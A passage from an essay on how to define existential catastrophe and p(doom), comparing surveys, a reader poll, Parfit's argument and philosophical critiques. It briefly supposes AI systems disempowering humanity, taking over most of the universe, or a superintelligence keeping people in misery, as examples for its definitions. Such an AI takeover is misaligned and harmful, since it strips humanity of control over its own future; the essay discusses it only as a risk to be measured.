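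In another objection, a reader accepted Bostrom's definition but disputed how the writer applied it. Bostrom's wording can cover AIs too, so there might be no existential catastrophe if they filled the galaxies with something valuable. The reader also thought that AIs willing to spare the solar system would probably do broadly good things elsewhere. That isn't certain, since AIs could leave humanity one star among billions of galaxies while giving up almost none of the available resources.

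Readers also disagreed about how much of its potential humanity would have to lose for the outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. One said a future with 1% of that potential would still be unbelievably good, although it should probably count on a literal reading. In practice, this reader used the term only for losses above about 99.999%. With a threshold that high, much of the gap between doom and existential catastrophe could disappear.

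Others thought it very unlikely that an AI would take over most of the universe but leave people alone. The writer answered that sparing humanity would take few resources, and that in any case a word's meaning should not depend on the speaker's forecast. The second point seems right, because people most need a common vocabulary when they expect different things to happen.

The original claim is logically sound, because a broad category can be more likely than a narrower one inside it. But it does not show that people who say 20% expect humanity to lose nearly everything in most other futures. They would reach 90% to 98% only if they shared the writer's forecast that AIs will probably take almost all of the universe and agreed that this would be a drastic loss.

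In a comment, one reader said they had always taken "doom" to mean something very bad happening to humanity, which might include the death of 10% of the population. On that reading, p(doom) can be higher than the probability of existential catastrophe, because it includes disasters from which humanity recovers. The writer had claimed the reverse. Among the 1,000 futures, 120 involve extinction or near-extinction, slightly more than the 115 in which a permanent loss is under way by 2100.

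### A poll about the mildest form of doom

In another online discussion, 21 readers answered a poll on the mildest outcome they would still call doom. The options ranged from a catastrophe of suffering, through extinction and mass death, to a world where everyone is much better off but inequality has grown. About 80% of the respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

Those 21 people were forum readers who chose to take part, not a random sample. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 58% and 95%. Some may also have disagreed with the order of the options, which the organiser invited them to question. One critic called many of the questions confused. The critic also said that several of the intermediate outcomes could not last because people who are powerless and in the way end up dead, which would make disempowerment an early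 stage of extinction.

The poll also collected probabilities, assuming that somebody builds AGI. The median estimate was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life, based on 12 answers, and also 15% for disempowerment without mass death. Because most respondents did not count disempowerment as doom, the organiser put the median p(doom) at 15%. Including disempowerment might raise the figure to around 30%, though one can't strictly add medians, and the later questions had only five to seven answers each.

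One participant put disempowerment without mass death at 60% and mass death at apparently 15%. The two outcomes exclude each other, so this person's p(doom) is 15% if disempowerment doesn't count and 75% if it does. This 60-point difference is far larger than any in the table of 1,000 futures.

### How surveys of researchers put the question

The best-known surveys of AI researchers combine extinction and disempowerment in one question, though they do not use the word "doom". AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) lists four rounds of its survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others, reports the results of the 2023 round.

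That round had three versions of the question, and each respondent saw at most one of them. All three were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause and the deadline. In a fourth question, about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, respondents divided 100% among outcomes ranging from very good to very bad.

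| Question in 2023 | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

The second result is odd because the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances. Yet the second outcome's mean is 3.2 points higher, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap in samples of this size. The much smaller 2022 round had the same pattern, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%. Perhaps respondents gave the second outcome a higher probability because a specific danger is easier to imagine than a general one.

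The 100-year limit lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. This is the only comparison that might, in principle, reveal something about recovery, because only the version without a deadline covers the superintelligence of 2400. But that version also covers every other AI disaster after the first 100 years, and probably few respondents were thinking of a near-extinction followed by a second attempt.

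The mean in the last row may be low because the question omits the word "disempowerment", but dividing 100% among several outcomes may also lead people to give less to each. The median is the same as in two of the direct questions. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave extinction-level outcomes a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording. The 38% comes from the question about long-run effects.

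Researchers answered the most recent round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general question. Across all three versions, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%; 51% of them put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

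The median has doubled since 2023, while the mean has risen by only about two points. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a few more respondents choosing 10% can move the median from 5% to 10%. In the combined answers, 51% were at or above 10%, so the median only just reached that level. Only a tenth of the invited researchers responded, and Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its list.

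The general question combines extinction with lasting disempowerment, so people with very different beliefs could give the same answer of 10%. One researcher might give 10% to extinction and 0% to disempowerment, while another might give 1% to extinction and 9% to disempowerment. If AI Impacts had surveyed them about extinction alone, their answers would have differed by a factor of ten.

Readers can easily miss differences in definition when estimates appear next to each other. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about half. It then gives the survey's median of 10% as the view of a broader group. Nanda's lower limit equals the survey's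 median, but the survey covers a wider range of outcomes.

### Other reasons why answers differ

Small changes in a question can affect the answers as much as the outcome it describes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey in which an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. The adapted question added a phrase about "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges instead of a blank space. The audience was also self-selected, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys. Nobody can tell from these results how much of the 34-point gap is due to the wording.

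Karger and colleagues found a larger effect in a 2023 study that asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events, and results from the different question formats differed by a factor of nearly a million. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers. Still, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys is weak evidence that their respondents understood "existential catastrophe" differently.

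People's answers vary widely even when the wording is identical. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of researchers' answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. When he put the same question to 241 language models, the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk itself. The models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of cases, and Kauk thinks the models probably echo published estimates. He also asked them for the most likely cause, but not whether people would die or only lose control, so their 10% is as hard to interpret as the researchers' answers.

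### Does recovery or disempowerment make the difference?

Nearly all of this evidence is about disempowerment. The argument over galaxies, the poll's 80% and the participant whose p(doom) could be 15% or 75% all depend on how people classify a future in which humanity survives under the control of AI. None of the AI Impacts questions varies the chance of recovery. The phrase "similarly permanent" in those questions seems to exclude a near-extinction that humanity recovers from, but respondents couldn't indicate whether they read it that way. The 2022 tournament avoided this problem by counting survivors.

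One outcome in the poll did involve recovery. An AGI overheats the Earth as it expands into space but saves about a thousand people in a bunker, and humans eventually repopulate the planet. The organiser's summary does not report how many people would call that doom.

The lack of evidence about recovery may not matter much for estimates of AI risk. Multiplying the Metaculus forecasts together, as we did earlier, gives about a 2.2% chance that AI kills at least 95% of people by 2100. If that is roughly right, how a definition treats recovery could change an estimate of AI risk by about two percentage points at most, and by less if many of those disasters leave nobody alive. How it treats disempowerment could change the estimate by far more, as the poll participant's answers show.

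Nuclear war, by contrast, does not directly put humanity under the permanent control of machines, so its share of existential risk depends mainly on what happens to the survivors. In the 1,000 futures, that share rises from 0.6% to 10.1% when every near-extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, and none of the increase comes from takeovers. The same would apply to a pandemic. Anyone who publishes an estimate for either should therefore say how they treat recovery, even if a statement about disempowerment would be more useful for AI.

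## Should a near-extinction that humanity recovers from count?

Anyone who publishes an estimate of existential risk has to decide whether to count a near-extinction followed by a good recovery. One reason to count it is that nobody in 2049 knows how the recovery will turn out, so a government that could stop the war would have the same reason to do so either way. If only wars with bad long-term outcomes count, people will learn which wars those were centuries too late to prevent them.

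This supports judging the war by what people could have known. But near-extinction deserves about as much effort as extinction only if recovery is unlikely. If survivors have a 95% chance of recovery, and a recovered future would be as good as ours, near-extinction destroys 5% of the future's expected value, so preventing it does a twentieth as much for the long run as preventing extinction. On this measure, a government that could cut either the chance of extinction by one percentage point or the chance of near-extinction by ten should cut the chance of extinction. If survivors had only a 10% chance of recovery, it should cut the chance of near-extinction, which would do nine times as much for the long run.

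An estimate can include the uncertainty about recovery, so we don't need to count every near-extinction just because recovery is so uncertain. Ada included it when she turned a 10% chance of war and an even chance of recovery into a 5% risk. Counting every near-extinction would give 10%, the figure we would get if we were sure that humanity would not recover.

A rebuilt civilisation might also do worse than ours, with harsher values or a more reckless superintelligence project. Under the 1 − rk test, this can make the war an existential catastrophe even when recovery is almost certain. This is a reason to count only some near-extinctions, because the survivors' descendants might instead be more careful than we are.

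### The people who die

In all three endings the war kills nearly 8 billion people, and it can seem callous not to call that an existential catastrophe because civilisation later flourishes. Bostrom's 2002 paper calls even the worst catastrophes so far "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that his threshold is far too high. His scheme classes world wars and plagues as endurable, and genocide as local. But people who commit genocide try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good, which the chapter considers a permanent limit on humanity's potential, in Bostrom's own sense.

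The objection also applies to the case where humanity recovers well. When 99.9% of people die, whole peoples disappear along with their languages and customs, and even a thriving civilisation in 2500 cannot bring them back.

Bostrom could reply that he is distinguishing kinds of loss, that the smaller ones are still tragic, and that "global catastrophe" is already a grave term. That is a fair defence of the wording. But Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that he also wanted limited resources to go to existential risks rather than lesser disasters, so the label affects who gets money. Ord is more moderate and supports some spending on large catastrophes because they can raise existential risk.

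The deaths are reason enough to prevent the war, whether or not we call it an existential catastrophe. If a funder ignores every disaster that isn't existential, changing the funder's rule would be better than broadening the definition.

### Parfit's comparison

The main argument against counting the war comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace with the two nuclear wars that Ord discusses, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone, and asked how much worse each outcome is than the one before. He expected most people to say that the larger gap is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the gap between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

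Parfit's reason was how long the future could be. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a day, civilisation so far would take up a fraction of a second. Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of future happiness, while people who care more about science, art and moral progress would regret losing the achievements of later centuries, which could be the greatest of all.

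If Parfit is right, using one term for both wars obscures the difference between losing most of a generation and losing all future generations.

Parfit's ranking depends on the last 1% rebuilding. If they never do, humanity also loses most of its future in the war that kills 99%. His comparison is closely related to Greaves's formula. At her 50% threshold, a war counts as an existential catastrophe exactly when the gap between peace and the war is larger than the gap between the war and extinction. At her 90% threshold, the first gap must be more than nine times as large as the second. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that the second gap is larger must therefore conclude that the war meets neither threshold, but someone who thinks the survivors would probably fail to rebuild should disagree with his ranking.

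People who want to count the war can reply that calling it "an existential catastrophe from which humanity recovered" keeps the distinction. Greaves describes a dictatorship that falls against the odds in much the same way. This works in a philosophy paper, but a headline that gives a percentage is too short to include "from which humanity recovered."

### How people judge the comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people would say. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" and left the cause of the disaster open. They also had it kill 80% of people instead of 99%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, 80% dying and extinction. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the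 one between 80% and 100% dying.

The researchers wrote four other versions and randomly assigned participants to them. The table shows the share who agreed with Parfit that the step from 80% to 100% was greater.

| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
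| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 British adults, 855 US adults, 196 students and 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk. The percentages exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the students who saw the basic version.

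Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants thought mainly of the immediate deaths and neglected the long term. They designed the zebra and sterility versions to weaken the focus on human deaths, and in Britain both roughly doubled agreement with Parfit. In the US, the increase for sterility could be due to chance. The last column is less informative than it looks because it rests on 65 answers from people recruited through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, many of whom had probably met Parfit's argument before.

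In the version with the happy future, participants are also told that humanity will return to its original size after the disaster. The basic version doesn't mention recovery, so some participants may have doubted that the survivors would ever recover, which would be a good reason to disagree with Parfit. The jump from 23% to 77% therefore doesn't show how much people care about the quality of the future as opposed to the chance of reaching it.

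The story's war is also much deadlier than the disaster in the experiment, which kills 80% of people. That disaster causes four times as many deaths as extinction would add, while the war of 2050 causes 999 times as many. People who judge by deaths alone would therefore see almost no difference between the war and extinction.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a Future of Life Institute article about the experiments, warns that laypeople's views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most have thought little about it. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit. Careful thought might lead people to his view, but this is only a correlation.

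Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China. About two thirds of participants in each country said that extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to future generations and the pain of the people dying. The first two are about the long term, so people seem to care about it when a survey offers it as a reason. The researchers did not ask about near-extinction but suggest comparing extinction with lesser catastrophes in future work.

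### Total, person-affecting and suffering-focused views

People who agree on the facts about recovery can still disagree about whether a near-extinction counts, because their ethical views differ. On a total view, the value of a history is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. Schubert and colleagues quote Bostrom's conservative estimate that the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ human lives. The 8 billion deaths in the war are less than a millionth of that number. If the war lowered the chance of reaching such a future by just one percentage point, the expected loss would be 10¹⁴ lives, more than 12,000 times the war's own death toll. Someone with this view should count the war only if it seriously damages the prospects of recovery or of what follows.

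Person-affecting views count only effects on particular people. Greaves notes that their implications for extinction are less clear. One simple version considers only the people alive in 2050 and treats each death as equally bad. The war kills all but 8 million of them, so it does 99.9% of the harm that extinction would do. By Greaves's formula, the war is an existential catastrophe at either threshold, even if recovery is certain. But a disaster that kills 60% of people would also count at the 50% threshold, so the term would mean little more than "an event that kills most people".

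Oddly, this view also makes the three endings look equally bad in 2050, because the superintelligence of 2400 in the bad-recovery case harms nobody who was alive then. The people of 2400 would see the endings very differently. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, takes the related position that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born.

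Other views prioritize reducing suffering over increasing happiness. Someone who holds a strong version might not regard a painless extinction as bad, but would still be horrified by a war in which billions burn or starve. Greaves's formula doesn't work for such a person because it measures every loss against extinction. Greaves thinks they would still need a concept of existential catastrophe, for instance to describe a permanent totalitarian regime, but would have to choose a different benchmark, and she doesn't say which.

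One could judge an event by how much it raises the chance of a future full of suffering. By that standard, the war of 2050 would count if it made a cruel superintelligence much more likely. The no-recovery case might then be better than a recovery in which the superintelligence keeps people alive in misery, because a few million herders cannot spread suffering across the galaxy. On a total view, the two outcomes could be about equally bad.

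### Critics of definitions based on potential

Cremer and Kemp argue that the usual definitions conceal choices like these. They call the most influential approach to existential risk "techno-utopian" and trace it to three sources: total utilitarianism, the belief that our moral priority is the very long-term future, and transhumanism, which values exploring posthuman ways of living. They think few people share all three.

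Their example is a society that lives fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's typology, this is an existential catastrophe, in the same broad category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Similarly, in the no-recovery case, if the farmers and herders of 2400 lead free and contented lives, it is not obvious why lacking advanced technology should make their world a catastrophe.

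A defender of Ord could answer that the herders have lost a choice, since people today could take up herding but the herders could not take up surgery or astronomy. If the herders could rebuild an industrial society but chose not to, they would still have their potential. This answer seems right for Ord's definition, but it doesn't defend Bostrom's, which counts a permanent plateau even if people choose it.

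Cremer and Kemp also think Ord's plan for humanity is circular. Ord wants us to make ourselves safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what our potential is. But we cannot know whether our potential is safe before we know what it consists of. They concede a reasonable reply, that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter and that an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good futures, whichever of them we prefer. We can therefore protect some options before ranking them. This reply helps less when protecting one good future means giving up another, as it might if a government had to choose between developing AI quickly and banning it.

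Their complaint about vagueness is easier to meet. They ask how much potential or expected value must disappear, and how likely it must be that the loss will last. Stating a threshold, such as Greaves's α, answers the first question but leaves "value" open for people to fill in themselves. Cremer and Kemp worry that this apparent neutrality hides values that Bostrom at least made explicit. Anyone who publishes an estimate therefore has good reason to say what they value as well as which threshold they use.

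They would prefer to divide the subject into four parts: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different kinds of society, the causes of global catastrophes, and the causes of extinction. Scientists could then study how many people a war would kill without first agreeing on a theory of value. But the chance that survivors rebuild is also a factual question, and it doesn't clearly belong to any of the four parts.

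*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) describes three waves of research on existential risk, each with different values and definitions. The first was transhumanist, the second grew out of longtermism and the effective altruism movement, and the third draws on fields such as disaster studies and focuses less on ethics. Beard and Torres regard the three as complementary. If so, it may not be worth waiting for a single definition that suits everyone.

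### Estimates that readers can take apart

Counting every near-extinction also makes estimates harder to compare. In the 1,000 imagined futures, it raises the total from 11.5% to 21%, even though the forecaster expects the same things to happen. A campaigner who wanted attention could nearly double the figure by choosing the broader definition, and a company that wanted to reassure customers could report a much lower one by counting only extinction.

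A larger headline estimate of existential risk might not change what the public wants governments to do. Coleman and colleagues gave some of their American participants a short course in weighing the size of a risk against its probability. Afterwards, this group's median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% among people who had not taken the course. The two groups gave almost exactly the same priority to preventing extinction over issues such as healthcare and education. This result is only a hint, because participants gave their own estimates rather than responding to published ones.

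A forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing separate figures for deaths, recovery and the final outcome. For the 1,000 futures, these would be:

- a 2% chance of extinction by 2100
- a 10% chance of near-extinction by 2100
- a 95% chance of recovery after near-extinction
- an 84% chance that a recovered civilisation does well in the long run
- a 90% chance that an uninterrupted civilisation does well in the long run

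Ada and Ben could each use these five figures to work out their own total and to see whether they disagreed with the forecaster about the facts or only about the label. But the last three figures are little more than guesses, and listing them with the other two can make them look equally reliable.

"Does well" is a yes-or-no label, but a civilisation can do well to different degrees. In 2025 MacAskill argued for paying more attention to how good the future would be if humanity survives, not only to whether it survives. Suppose the recovered civilisation lasts as long as ours would have, but a small elite controls the superintelligence and uses it mostly for its own comfort. The future might then be worth 40% of what it could have been, although nothing has ruined it. If our own civilisation was heading for the same result, the war did not cause that shortfall.

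Baum and colleagues sort possible futures into trajectories, which requires no threshold. Besides catastrophe and technological transformation, the trajectories include a status quo one, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is, and an astronomical one, in which it spreads beyond the Earth. Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, which makes it a poor standard for judging the war. A government with a limited budget would still need probabilities and values to decide which trajectories to work on.

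### Choosing a definition for a purpose

A government can decide what to prevent without using the label. It needs to know how much harm each danger is likely to do and how far its money would reduce that danger. Even leaving aside the distant future, a programme that lowered the chance of the war by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation, which would be reason enough for most governments to pay for it. Whether the programme should come before work on preventing extinction depends on the chance of recovery and on how much weight the government gives to people who do not yet exist.

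Forecasters need events that a judge can check, so that their scores don't depend on whether the judge agrees with Parfit. A fall in population of at least 90% is far easier to verify than a loss of potential. Recovery can then be a separate outcome with a later date, as in the model question.

When communicating with the public, it matters most that people understand the words as the speaker does. Cremer and Kemp report that the media have repeatedly presented Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction, although it also covers unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. Adding disasters from which humanity recovers would make this misunderstanding worse. A newspaper could instead report a 2% chance that everyone dies this century, and a further 10% chance that at least nine in ten people die but some survive. It could add that the survivors' descendants would probably rebuild,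 and that nobody has been able to test this.
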